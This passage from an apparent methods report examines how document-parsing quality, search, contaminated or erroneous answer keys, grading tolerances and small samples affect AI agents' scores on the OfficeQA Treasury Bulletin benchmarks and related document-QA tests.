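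Seeing the page correctly is not enough to answer this kind of question. Three people, who can read a scan without this software, averaged 51.1 percent when given the right pages. Their most common mistake was picking a figure closely related to the one the question asked for, such as total public debt instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also made unit and typing errors.

Agents can do even less about bad parsing when they have only the parser's output. In another experiment, Databricks used its own harness and changed only the parser that produced the text files. With the same three models, accuracy averaged 50.4 percent on text from Databricks' parser, 38.4 percent on Docling's and 31.1 percent on unstructured.io's. The agents could search, reread and calculate for up to 200 steps, but more steps would seldom reveal a wrong digit in the file.

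Price did not reliably predict the quality of the text. Parsing the archive cost $2,670 with unstructured.io and $178 with Databricks' own product. Databricks ran its competitors' parsers as well as its own, so a different configuration might have narrowed the gaps.

Some agent benchmarks avoid the parsing problem by giving every agent the same parsed text. *AGORA* (2026), which tests agents on workplace documents, supplies byte-identical text for its PDFs. Of 764,550 PDF pages, 31,300 (4.1 percent) failed to parse, and the benchmark leaves them out of both the questions and the files. Because agents can't lose points by choosing a poor OCR program, *AGORA* compares their search and reasoning more fairly, but it doesn't test how they would handle raw scans.

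The checkers confirmed AGORA's answers against the processed text, so the answer key could contain parsing errors. An agent that could see the original page might then be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### OfficeQA Pro V2

In mid-2026, Databricks released a second version of its benchmark to find out whether progress on the Treasury Bulletins carries over to documents that developers haven't seen. *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes 90 questions about roughly 1,400 PDFs, totaling about 120,000 pages, of the US government's accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024. A question draws on 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two in the first version. Software agents wrote the questions, and people then reviewed them. An answer counts only if it matches exactly.

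The oldest pages pose problems that ordinary office files don't. They use the long s, which looks like an f, so "Treasury" is easily misread. Some tables are wide foldouts, and others are rows of text. One question asks for John Jay's earnings as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793 and the numbers of the payment warrants. The page lists four payments to him, with "do.", short for "ditto", in place of repeated words. A system has to read the amounts, interpret "do." correctly and keep only the payments from July and November. Even if a parser copied every character of a row correctly, the model might not be able to tell whose payment it was if the row above ended up in a different chunk.

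Databricks tested OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, the standard harness for each company, and then ran models in Genie, its own agent for questions about company data. Genie uses Databricks' parser to process the files in advance, while the standard harnesses have to extract the text themselves. The announcement reports two averages.

| Models compared | Standard harnesses | Genie | Gain |
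|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 points |
| Five models tested in both | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 points |

Adding the second gain to the first baseline gives 61.5 percent, which is higher than the 60 percent that Genie's best single configuration scored. The averages cover different models, because the four models in the first row have scores that add up to 150, while the scores of all five in the second add up to only 130. The second set probably includes more small models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 15.6 percent in Claude Code.

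Small models may gain more from Genie because they handle scans less well, or because they need more help with searching and planning. The averages can't separate these explanations because Genie changes both the parser and the harness.

Results from the first version show that either change alone could produce a gain of this size. In Codex, switching from raw PDFs to parsed files raised GPT-5.4's score from 36.1 to 56.4 percent. On files parsed by the same program, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3 percent in Google's harness and 42.9 percent in the one Databricks wrote.

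Databricks sells both Genie and the parser, so it benefits if readers credit the whole package, but it does give some evidence that parsing matters. It found that Fable 5 in Claude Code looped through attempts to parse many documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per question. In Genie, the cost fell to roughly $4 and the score rose by 14.4 points. This fits the idea that parsing was the main obstacle for Fable 5, but a harness that stopped the loops might have helped without a better parser.

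The $4 leaves out the cost of parsing the archive in advance. Databricks paid $178 to parse the 89,000 pages of the first archive, and at that rate 120,000 pages would cost about $240. Spread over 90 questions, that adds less than $3 each, so Genie would still be far cheaper for Fable 5. A company that asks only a handful of questions about a large archive would benefit less, because it has to pay to parse every page before it gets the first answer.

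Separately running the standard harnesses on the parsed files and Genie on the raw PDFs would separate the causes. Databricks has published the parsed archive along with the questions, so other researchers can do the first run without its help.

It would also help to know what the agents that wrote the questions were reading. If they searched text from Databricks' parser, they couldn't easily have written questions about figures the parser had lost, and the test would favour Genie in the same way that DocBench's questions favour PyMuPDF.

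### The newest scores on both versions

The latest published results are from mid-2026, and newer models probably do better. These results come from different harnesses and input types, so the scores don't form a single ranking.

| Benchmark | System | What it worked from | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | Parsewise's own system | its own processing of the archive | 58.7% |
| OfficeQA Pro | Claude Fable 5 | probably raw PDFs | 57.9% |
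| OfficeQA Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Databricks' test harness | parsed files | 57.1% |
| OfficeQA Pro | GPT-5.5, Codex | raw PDFs | 52.6% |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Winning team in a student competition | the team's own system | 63.3% |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Claude Fable 5, Genie | parsed files | about 60% |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | raw PDFs | about 45% |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | raw PDFs | 33.3% |
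| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | raw PDFs | 15.6% |

The two approximate scores for Fable 5 follow from its gain in Genie, which Databricks gives as 14.4 points or 32 percent.

The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the first version come from Parsewise, which sells document software and reports its own system in first place, ahead of Fable 5 by one question out of 133. With so few questions, a score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and about ten on the second version, so neither that lead nor the student team's three-question lead over Genie means much.

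OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) calls GPT-5.5 the first model to pass 50 percent in an agent harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 54.1 percent in Claude's harness with parsed files, so the claim can only be true for raw PDFs, which were presumably GPT-5.5's input.

OpenAI also advertises that GPT-5.5 makes 46 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.4, which doesn't match the scores. On raw PDFs, GPT-5.4 got 36.1 percent right and GPT-5.5 got 52.6 percent, which is 46 percent more correct answers. Wrong answers fell from 85 to 63, or by 26 percent.

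Arnav Singhvi, a Databricks engineer quoted in the announcement, credits much of the gain to parsing and says GPT-5.4 could not extract all the digits from older scans. He also says GPT-5.4 sometimes ran unnecessary searches, so part of the improvement has nothing to do with reading. It is unclear from the announcement whether GPT-5.5 reads the scans better because it now looks at the pages or because it uses OCR programs more skilfully. This matters less than the size of the gain to someone choosing a system, but someone measuring reading skill needs to know whether the 16 extra points come from the model's vision or its use of OCR software.

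If Fable 5's score on the first version came from raw PDFs, it matches what Opus 4.6 achieved with parsed files a few months earlier, and agents are getting better at handling scans unaided, at least on this archive. On the second version, the same model's score drops to about 45 percent with raw files. The pages in that version are older and the questions need about three times as many documents, but we can't tell from these results how much each difference contributes to the drop.

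## How far can the questions, answer keys and graders mislead?

A benchmark can give every system perfect text and still produce a misleading score. The model may be able to answer without reading the document, or the builders may have picked questions that suit one system. The answer key can contain mistakes, and the grader (the program or person that compares each reply with the key) can make them too.

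### Answers the model already knows

Annual reports and government statistics are widely available online, so language models learn some of the figures in training. The usual check is a no-document control, in which the tester asks the same questions without the file. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions with the file and 30 without it. If the 80 include those 30, the model correctly answered 50 of the 70 questions for which it needed the file, or 71 percent.

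Databricks ran such a control while building OfficeQA and found that models could answer some questions from memory. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that some models could state the average forward rates implied by Treasury yields for December 1995 without looking anything up. *Introducing OfficeQA*, Databricks' announcement of the first version, describes a question that asked for a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ, on Treasury bond rates before and after the end of the Second World War. The model recalled the rates from training and calculated the right statistic. Databricks removed such questions, which left 246.

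Databricks ran the filter with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and newer models can recall some answers that those two could not. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 3 of OfficeQA Pro's 133 questions correctly without documents, and GPT-5.4 answered 1. Exact recall can therefore explain only about two percentage points of their scores, but this check has to be repeated for every new model.

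Models recall approximate figures more often than exact ones. When Databricks accepted answers within 5 percent of the key, the scores of models given no documents rose to between 17 and 24 percent. A model that knows roughly how large a figure should be can choose between two readings of a blurred digit or notice that a column has shifted. It lacks that knowledge for a private company's files, so tests on Treasury statistics may understate the damage that bad parsing does to answers about those files.

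Models can also answer some questions by searching the web instead of reading the file. With web search but no access to the archive, GPT-5.4 answered 15 of the 133 questions. Claude and Gemini answered 4 each, but Claude ran out of output space before answering about 80 percent of the questions, so its result is weak evidence of what can be found online. The questions and answers are also on GitHub. No model cited them in these tests, but a later agent could find them, and a later model could learn them in training. For OfficeQA Pro V2, Databricks removed questions that models could answer from memory or web search alone, but it has since published that benchmark too.

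A tester can also check whether a model is answering from memory by changing a figure in the gold text and asking again. A model that relies on memory will give the old figure instead of the new one.

### How the choice of questions tilts a comparison

Suppose two parsers each garble the evidence for 10 of 100 questions, with no question in common. A model answers correctly exactly when the evidence is intact, so it scores 90 percent with either parser. To make the benchmark harder, its builders then drop every question that the model answers correctly from parser A's text. Only the 10 that A garbled are left, so the model scores zero with A and 100 percent with B.

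If the builders instead keep only the questions the model can answer from A's text, to make sure they are answerable, 90 questions remain. A then scores 100 percent and B scores 89 percent, even though the parsers are equally good and only the filter has changed.

Real filters are less extreme, but several benchmarks use one of these two kinds.

| Benchmark | Filter | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
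| OfficeQA Pro | Dropped questions that two agents both answered from Databricks' parsed files | Lowers the scores of those agents and of that parser |
| pdfQA | Dropped questions that GPT-4o-mini answered from the source file | Leaves questions that are hard even with perfect text |
| OHRBench | Kept questions that GPT-4o could answer from gold text | Leaves questions on which parsing errors matter more |
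| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Kept questions whose answers other agents helped to verify | Removes some questions that agents can't solve |

The filter in OfficeQA Pro puts Databricks, which made the benchmark, at a disadvantage. It was likely to keep questions that Databricks' parser garbled and to drop those that only a rival parser would garble. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain the parser's 12-point lead over Docling, and may even have reduced it.

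Filters like this also make older models look worse than they are. Suppose two agents each have a 70 percent chance of answering any given question correctly. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on about 49, which the builders drop. On the remaining 51, each agent's original answers score only 41 percent, but a third agent of the same ability would score 70. Rerunning the first two agents would remove this effect of luck, and Databricks did rerun its older models with updated harnesses. However, questions that expose those models' real weaknesses would remain.

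pdfQA's filter was harsher. Schimanski and colleagues dropped 78 percent of the human-written questions that had passed their quality checks. GPT-4o-mini would score close to zero on the rest, so the benchmark can't compare it fairly with other models.

InduOCRBench is harder to interpret because its paper, *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, reports two different scores for gold text. It gives 100 percent on all eleven difficult document types, but in its comparison of text with page images, GPT-5 averaged only 89.8 percent with gold text, 16.2 points above its score with OCR output. The paper reports the same average loss in another analysis, so 89.8 is probably the real average. The 100 percent could be the result of keeping only questions GPT-5 could answer from gold text, or of rescaling the scores to set gold text at 100, but the paper describes neither step. Anyone who took the 100 percent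 literally would overestimate the average loss from OCR by about ten points.

GPT-5 wrote most of InduOCRBench's questions and also answered them, which may have raised its score on gold text. For tables that run across pages and for multi-column pages, it wrote questions that target the structure parsers tend to lose, in categories with names like "Cross-Page Continuity Attack". Such questions make sense in a stress test, but the losses of 22 and 32 points on those two types are probably larger than a company would see on its staff's everyday questions.

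### Errors in the answer key

Hand checks of pdfQA found faults in 12 percent of the synthetic questions and 9 percent of the human-written ones. The samples had only 200 and 100 questions, so the true rates could be about five points higher or lower. The annotators agreed on 93 percent of the synthetic items, so it isn't always clear what counts as an error.

A difficulty filter raises the share of errors like these. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly doesn't match it, and the filter keeps the question as a hard one. At 12 percent, pdfQA's 1,982 synthetic questions contain about 240 errors. If all of those were among the roughly 6,100 questions that passed the quality checks, the error rate before the difficulty filter was about 4 percent, and the filter tripled it. The estimate is rough because the filter will also have removed some questions where GPT-4o-mini matched the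 wrong answer.

The same thing could have happened in OfficeQA Pro, which also kept the questions that agents got wrong. In *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, Bozhinov claims that 15 of the benchmark's 133 official answers are out of date. He writes for Parsewise, whose system scored 58.7 percent against the official key. He says it found better figures for those questions in later bulletins, some published more than ten years afterwards.

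Databricks' own checks could easily have missed such errors. After someone wrote a question, a second annotator answered it from the same PDF pages, which can't show a revision published in a later issue. Reviewers then looked at questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers, and corrected the key if an agent was right. But agents often miss revisions too, so a person and several agents could all give the same outdated figure. The benchmark normally asks for the latest revision, so the key would be wrong.

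The claim is unconfirmed, though, and Parsewise benefits if people believe it. Bozhinov writes that the company is working with Databricks to verify the revisions, but his post gives no outcome. A Parsewise summary page presents the 15 answers as superseded without mentioning that the check is pending.

Parsewise also reports a revised score of 69.9 percent, or 93 correct answers, which adds all 15 disputed answers to its original 78. A fair audit would also check for errors among the 78 answers that matched the key and regrade the other systems. Claude Fable 5, which was one question behind on the official key, may have given some of the same revised answers, so its official score isn't comparable with Parsewise's 69.9 percent.

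If all 15 corrections are right, a system that always found the latest figure could score at most 118 out of 133, or 89 percent, against the current key. The benchmark requires careful searching, but the key would also give undeserved points to a system that stopped at the first plausible figure.

Databricks has revised the OfficeQA answer key. Some questions changed between the first announcement and the March 2026 paper, which thanks GitHub users for suggesting corrections. Two published scores may therefore rest on different keys, so anyone reporting a score should state which version they used.

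For OfficeQA Pro V2, independent agents attempted each question from scratch, and Databricks kept only questions whose answers human reviewers judged unambiguously correct. The announcement doesn't give an error rate from a later check.

Other answer keys also contain mistakes, including DocBench's answer about who wrote the hurricane article and many of the German answers in MultiOCR-QA. These mistakes don't lower every system's score equally. If a language model wrote the key, similar models gain an advantage, as Gemini 3 Flash may have done on ParseBench's charts.

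### What counts as a correct answer?

The simplest automatic grader, string matching, looks for the answer key's wording in the reply. This works badly when systems answer in full sentences, because a correct reply may be worded differently from the key, as with "fourteen offices" and "14 offices". For DocBench, Zou and colleagues compared two automatic graders with human judgement on 200 answers. String matching agreed with the human judgement on 55 percent of them, and GPT-4 as a judge agreed on 98 percent.

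A judge that is 98 percent reliable can separate systems that are ten points apart, but close results are less certain. If the same rate held for all 1,102 questions, about 22 verdicts would differ from a person's, and GPT-4 with file upload led GPT-4 in the parse-then-read pipeline by only 21 questions. The judge's mistakes would partly cancel out if they were random, but they could decide which system ranked higher if they tended to favour one style of reply. The 98 percent figure describes GPT-4 judging answers from 2024, not later judges.

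Some benchmarks ask the judge for a grade. pdfQA uses a scale of 1 to 5, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 4.54 on its text questions. A model would get that average if 54 percent of its answers earned a 5 and the rest earned a 4, or if 88.5 percent earned a 5 and the rest were completely wrong and earned a 1. These two models would be very different to work with, so the share of answers at each grade is more useful than the average.

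Shaik and colleagues grade their longer office tasks claim by claim, which makes each judgement simpler. But the share of claims one system gets right can't be compared with the share of questions another answers correctly.

Other benchmarks attach a grading rule to each answer. In *XL-DocBench*, one stored answer is "land-use change (especially deforestation)", and its rule requires an exact match, ignoring capitalization. Applied literally, the rule would reject "land-use change, mainly deforestation", although most people would accept it.

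Numbers are easier to grade because a program can measure how far off they are:

relative error = |answer − correct value| ÷ |correct value| × 100

The grader accepts an answer if its relative error is within a chosen tolerance. Databricks reports results at tolerances of 0, 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, and uses 0 for its main scores. The table applies those tolerances to different kinds of mistakes, including the shipping company's misread total.

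| Mistake | Answer | Correct value | Relative error | Smallest tolerance that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight imprecision | 543.1 million | 543 million | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| One misread digit in a sum | 996 | 1,001 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Outdated table | 42,587 | 44,174 | 3.6% | 5% |
| Typing slip | 0.8525 | 0.88525 | 3.7% | 5% |
| Misread first digit | 608 | 508 | 19.7% | none |

A grader can't tell what caused an error from its size alone. A tolerance of 1 percent accepts harmless rounding, but also the 996 that came from misreading 418 as 413. With a tolerance of 5 percent, models can even score around 20 percent from memory.

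Zero tolerance has the opposite problem, because it counts a rounding error the same as a misread table. When Databricks gave its agents the right pages as parsed text, most of the remaining errors came from wrong formulas or imprecise final answers, for instance when the agent rounded too early. In many of these cases, the agent had probably read the page correctly. Reporting scores at several tolerances, as Databricks does, at least shows how many answers were nearly right.

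Different software can also grade the same benchmark differently. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses an adapted version of Databricks' grader but accepts numbers within 1 percent. For text answers it uses substring matching, which could accept a reply that hedges between two answers if one is right.

EvalScope's version of OfficeQA may not contain the same questions as OfficeQA Pro, though both have 133. Its sample question, about defence spending in 1940, is the one Databricks gave as an example of an easy question in its first announcement. That announcement counted 113 hard questions out of 246, which leaves 133 easy ones, while the later paper counts 133 hard and 113 easy. A score from EvalScope shouldn't be compared with Databricks' figures until someone has checked which questions EvalScope uses.

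### How well do people do?

To show how hard OfficeQA is, three annotators answered 30 questions chosen at random from the full set of 246. Sampling from the full set was fairer to the agents than sampling from OfficeQA Pro, which contains only questions that at least one agent had failed. The annotators had helped write the benchmark, but none answered a question they had written or reviewed.

| What they received | People | Agents reading PDFs | Minutes per question, people | Minutes per question, agents |
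|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle pages | 51.1% | 71.1% | 19.2 | 5.3 |
| Whole archive | 34.6% | 50.0% | 31.4 | 15.4 |

With oracle pages, the 20-point gap means that each agent answered about six more of the 30 questions correctly than each person did. Three people answering the same 30 questions provide less information than one person answering 90 different ones, because all three are likely to miss the same hard questions. The margin of error on the gap is therefore between 14 and 24 points, depending on how alike their results were. The agents probably did better than these three people, but the study can't show whether the real gap is nearer 5 points or 35.

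Three people are also a very small sample. With the whole archive, one annotator appears to have answered only about 10 percent of the questions correctly, while the other two averaged about 47 percent. Those two nearly matched the agents' 50 percent, so most of the gap between people and agents in that test comes from one person.

The annotators may also have hurried. They knew they were being timed and spent 31 minutes per question on the whole archive, while Databricks had earlier reported an average of 50 minutes for people solving a sample of the benchmark, though the questions and solvers may also have differed. Their unit and typing errors had little to do with reading. When one question asked for millions, an annotator wrote 19.519 trillion where the key had 19,519,306. The typing slip in the table of tolerances was also an annotator's. Agents do their arithmetic in code and never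 made that kind of slip.

So the human score of 51.1 percent doesn't mean that people misread half the pages, and an agent that beats it hasn't been shown to read better than a person. A human score isn't an upper limit either, since systems have already passed the one on DocBench. If a tenth of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, even someone who makes no mistakes would score only about 90 percent.

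## How can reading skill be separated from pipeline errors?

The most direct method is to repair one stage of the pipeline, rerun the same questions and count how many more answers are correct. Databricks did this for both parsing and search in its OfficeQA Pro study of March 2026, so we can roughly estimate how many wrong answers each stage caused.

### One set of questions, four kinds of input

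OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins from 1939 to 2025, an archive of about 89,000 pages with more than 26 million numbers. According to Databricks, the questions need no more than high school mathematics, but many take several steps. One requires fitting a straight line to the yearly interest on the federal debt from 1961 to 1967, then calculating the difference between the line's forecast for 1968 and the actual figure, to six decimal places. A system has to find eight numbers and read them all correctly, because Databricks' main scores allow no numerical error.

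Databricks removed the PDFs' inaccurate text layers, so this is in effect a test on scans. The same agents would probably lose fewer points on digital PDFs with a good text layer.

Each agent ran in its maker's own harness under four conditions. It had either the whole archive or only the oracle pages, as either PDFs or text from Databricks' parser, and it ran with every combination (a crossed design). The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 133.

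| Agent | Whole archive, PDF | Whole archive, parsed | Oracle pages, PDF | Oracle pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% (64) | 54.1% (72) | 60.9% (81) | 66.9% (89) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% (48) | 56.4% (75) | 54.9% (73) | 65.4% (87) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% (24) | 29.3% (39) | 39.1% (52) | 46.6% (62) |

On the raw archive, Claude answered 16 more questions correctly than GPT-5.4. On the parsed archive, where both agents had the same text, GPT-5.4 led by 3, a margin that could easily be luck. The raw scores alone would therefore overstate Claude's advantage in reading financial documents. In Databricks' own harness, Claude was ahead again on the same parsed files, by 57.1 to 51.1 percent. Taken together, the parsed runs are better evidence that the two are about equal on this material than that either is the better reader.

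### Dividing the loss between parsing and search

Claude answered 8 more questions correctly (6 points) with parsed text, whether it worked from the whole archive or the oracle pages. Using the oracle pages instead of the whole archive added 17 correct answers (13 points) in either format. Fixing both stages added 25, so parsing accounts for 8 and search for 17, whichever is fixed first.

For GPT-5.4, the shares depend on the order of the repairs.

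| Order | Points from parsing | Points from oracle pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing first | 20.3 | 9.0 | 29.3 |
| Oracle pages first | 10.5 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| Average of the two | 15.4 | 13.9 | 29.3 |

Either parsing or search can account for two thirds of the loss in the table, depending on which repair the tester tries first. The usual solution is to average each repair's gain over all the orders, which economists call the Shapley value. The shares then add up to the whole loss and don't depend on the order. For Gemini, the averages are 9.4 points for parsing and 19.2 for oracle pages, so search was the bigger problem.

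The average gain of 15.4 points is a fair summary, but nobody would see that gain in practice. A company that uses GPT-5.4 on an archive of scans could expect something like the 20-point gain from parsing, if its files resemble those tested. A company whose staff always upload the right page could expect a gain of about 10 points.

The order of the repairs matters because parsed files help with search as well as reading. GPT-5.4 had to run OCR on raw scans before it could search them. Parsed files can be searched immediately, and oracle pages make search unnecessary, so either repair can fix a question that failed because the agent never found the table. Parsing alone fixed 27 of GPT-5.4's questions, oracle pages alone fixed 25, and the two together fixed 39. If neither repair ever spoils a correct answer, at least 27 + 25 − 39 = 13 of these questions were fixed by each repair on its own.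 The same calculation gives at least 5 for Gemini and 0 for Claude.

A summary of a parser's gains can mislead if it doesn't say whether the model was given oracle pages or the whole archive. Databricks reports an average gain of 16.1 percent for its parser, which matches the runs with oracle pages, where the relative gains were 9.9, 19.2 and 19.2 percent. On the whole archive, the gains were 12.5, 56.3 and 62.4 percent, an average of 43.7 percent. The smaller average is the better estimate of how much the parser improved reading, and the larger one is closer to what a user with a big archive would notice.

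Three stages can be repaired in six orders, and testing every order takes eight runs. Changing several stages at once saves runs, but the tester can't tell how much each change contributed. For instance, the 24-point gain that Databricks reports for its Genie agent on OfficeQA Pro V2 comes from a new parser and a new harness together.

### What the four scores leave out

With both repairs in place, Claude still missed 44 questions, GPT-5.4 missed 46 and Gemini missed 71. Some of these misses may still be due to parsing, because the parsed text contains errors and leaves out all figures. The parsing share above is therefore probably too low, and the reading share too high. In some of the remaining errors, the agents used the wrong formula, such as sample variance where the question called for population variance, or relied on numbers they had taken from the web.

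Running the model on gold text (checked transcriptions) would show how much accuracy is still lost to parsing errors. This wouldn't require the whole archive, only the pages needed to answer the questions. If each question needs three or four pages, someone would have to transcribe and check about 400 to 530 pages, compared with the 8,561 that OHRBench's annotators corrected.

Databricks also sells the parser it tested, and another product's parsed files could have been much worse. In Databricks' own harness, the choice among three parsers changed the agents' average score by 19 points, more than the 12.5 points they gained on average by switching from the raw archive to Databricks' parsed files. Poor text also cost more to use, with agents spending an average of $8.18 per question on Docling's text and $5.29 on Databricks'.

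For this comparison, Databricks reduced every parser's output to plain text in reading order and discarded the coordinates. The parsers might rank differently in a pipeline that uses coordinates, for example to show the agent the part of the page a number came from.

### The same pages with a different reader

The parsing gap also changes with the software around the model. Databricks gave models the oracle pages in a single call, with web search but no other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.1 percent with page images and 57.1 percent with parsed text. Its agent, which had the same pages as files, gained much less from parsed text.

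| Model | Gain from parsed text, single call | Gain from parsed text, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 points | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |

In single calls, Claude appears to need a parser far more than the other models do. In an agent harness, it needs one least, apparently because its tools already recover most of the numbers from the scans. GPT-5.4 answered 87 questions from parsed oracle pages in both settings, so the extra tools did not raise its total when it already had good text.

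The single-call runs differed in prompt layout as well as document format. With page images, the instructions went into a system message, a separate block that tells the model how to behave. With parsed text, Databricks put the instructions, the document and the question into one user message. This difference is unlikely to explain a 21-point gain, but it could account for a few answers, and a tester can easily avoid it.

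Databricks had found even larger reversals on the 246 questions of the first OfficeQA release, with the models of late 2025.

| System | Gain from parsed text |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, single call with oracle pages | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.1, single call with oracle pages | 32.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, agent with the whole archive | 30.2 points |
| GPT-5.1, agent with the whole archive | 9.1 points |

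The agents' results are hard to compare because their PDFs were processed differently. Databricks uploaded GPT-5.1's PDFs to OpenAI's file search service, which parses and indexes them automatically. Claude's agent got a folder of PDFs and had to install its own software to read them. GPT-5.1's 9-point gain therefore measures Databricks' parser against OpenAI's, while Claude's 30-point gain measures Databricks' parser against whatever software the agent managed to set up.

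The single calls don't have this problem, but their results quickly went out of date. By March 2026, in comparable runs without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points from parsed text and GPT-5.4 gained 6, whereas the earlier Claude model had benefited less than the earlier GPT model. The questions differed, since OfficeQA Pro keeps only the harder ones, but a parsing gap measured on one version of a model is still a poor guide to the gap on the next.

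### Could the difference be luck?

Another 133 questions about the same archive would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates how much:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 50 percent on 133 questions, that is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 133), or 4.3 points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 6 points. Claude's 6-point gain from parsing is about the same size, so it could easily be chance.

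But the two runs used the same questions, and a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. McNemar's test, a paired test, takes advantage of this by counting only the questions whose verdict changed between runs. If parsing made no difference, a changed question would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The result depends on how many questions changed as well as on the net gain, and Claude's net gain of 8 could have come from very different numbers of changed questions.

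| Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net gain | Chance of a difference this large if parsing had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 15% |
| 28 | 20 | 8 | 31% |

The totals alone can't show which row is closest to the truth, so a benchmark should publish whether each answer was correct in every run. Whichever row is right, GPT-5.4's gain of 27 correct answers on the whole archive is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if its two runs had no correct answers in common, with 75 repaired and 48 broken, a difference of at least 27 would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

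The evidence that parsing helped in general goes beyond Claude's 8 questions. Parsed text beat PDFs in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models in two agent settings and in single calls with and without web search. The comparisons share their questions, so they aren't 12 independent tests, but an ineffective parser would be very unlikely to produce this result.

The order effect is less certain. GPT-5.4 gained 9.8 points (13 questions) more from parsing on the whole archive than on oracle pages. That difference combines four scores, and if the four runs were independent, its standard error would be about 8.5 points. The runs share questions, which probably makes the error smaller, but I would not be surprised if a rerun changed the difference from 13 questions to 8 or 18.

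A larger benchmark would help. If a fifth of the questions change verdict between two runs, a little more than in the middle row of the table, a 6-point gain is about one and a half standard errors on 133 questions. Reaching two standard errors, the usual threshold, takes about 220 questions. Repeating each run also helps, because an agent may answer the same question differently each time. Databricks ran its agents up to four times and took the most common answer. The weaker agents gained more from this than the stronger ones, which suggests that their answers varied more.

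### Repairs on ordinary long documents

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) applies the same method to MMLongBench-Doc, whose reports, papers and brochures are closer to everyday office files. The paper mainly tests Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that answers in one pass without tools. The researchers gave it the annotated evidence pages in five forms and kept everything else the same.

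| Form of the oracle pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Embedded text | 31.9% |
| Text from a parser (PaddleOCR-VL) | 38.8% |
| Page images | 45.6% |
| Embedded text and page images | 51.6% |
| Parser text and page images | 52.5% |

Replacing the embedded text with a parser's output gains 6.9 points when the model has only text and 0.9 points when it also has the page images. A team could therefore conclude from the same documents either that the parser matters or that it hardly matters. Similarly, when several sources of text were compared on digital PDFs, the best and the worst were 15.7 points apart without page images and 4.2 points apart with them. On scans, the choice of parser mattered even with images.

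Increasing the image resolution from the lowest setting to the highest raised scores on table questions by 17.1 points when the model had only images, but did not raise them when it also had parsed text.

The study also helps explain why oracle pages improve accuracy. Removing one evidence page from questions that need several cut accuracy from 39.2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent. Keeping all the evidence but adding up to 18 other pages from the same document cut accuracy from 54.4 to 43.2 percent. Providing only the oracle pages avoids both problems, so the 13 points that Claude gained from them in the Treasury test may include some questions where it had already found the right table but then used a number from the wrong one.

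At every step from 0 to 18 extra pages, some wrong answers became right and some right ones became wrong. The model always picked its most likely next word, so these changes did not come from random variation between runs. At several steps the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the totals would think those steps had no effect.

A single line in the prompt can lower accuracy more than a poor parser does. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence lacked the answer reduced its accuracy on answerable questions from 52.5 to 41.4 percent. If the gold-text run and the parser run use different instructions, the difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of parsing.

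Given oracle pages, parsed text and page images, the model still got nearly half the answerable questions wrong. Most of these errors are probably reading errors, since a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 59.1 percent on the same input. However, the experiment has no gold text, and its oracle pages are only as good as the annotators' choices. Larger models and agents may also respond differently to the same repairs.

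### Labelling failures by hand

Crossed runs are expensive, so many researchers instead read the wrong answers and assign each one to the pipeline stage where the error arose. This method needs no gold text, and it can find causes that no rerun would isolate, such as the model misunderstanding the question.

*DocScope* (2026), a long-document benchmark, sorts nearly 200 errors made by four models according to the stage where they occurred, from finding the page to giving the final answer, and then by the kind of error within that stage.

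| Stage | Most common error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the page | Wrong location, 56.1% | not reported here |
| Finding the region on the page | Wrong location, 32.7% | Misperceived content, 30.8% |
| Final answer | Misunderstood question, 30.3% | Faulty reasoning or calculation, 27.3% |

These are shares within a stage, so they can't be added up to measure the overall effect of search or reading errors. The counts are also small. The last two shares are consistent with 10 and 9 errors out of 33, and if those are the counts, changing one label could reverse their order.

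Error labels also depend on judgement. Databricks describes an agent that had to fit a curve to the US government's yearly surplus or deficit for the calendar years 1989 to 2013. For eight of those years it used the fiscal-year figure, and its final answer was off by 31.6 percent. If the two figures are in different tables, this looks like a search error. If they are in neighbouring columns of one table, it looks like a reading error, or a parsing error if the parser had lost the column headings. Two careful people could label the error differently if they didn't check exactly what the agent received.

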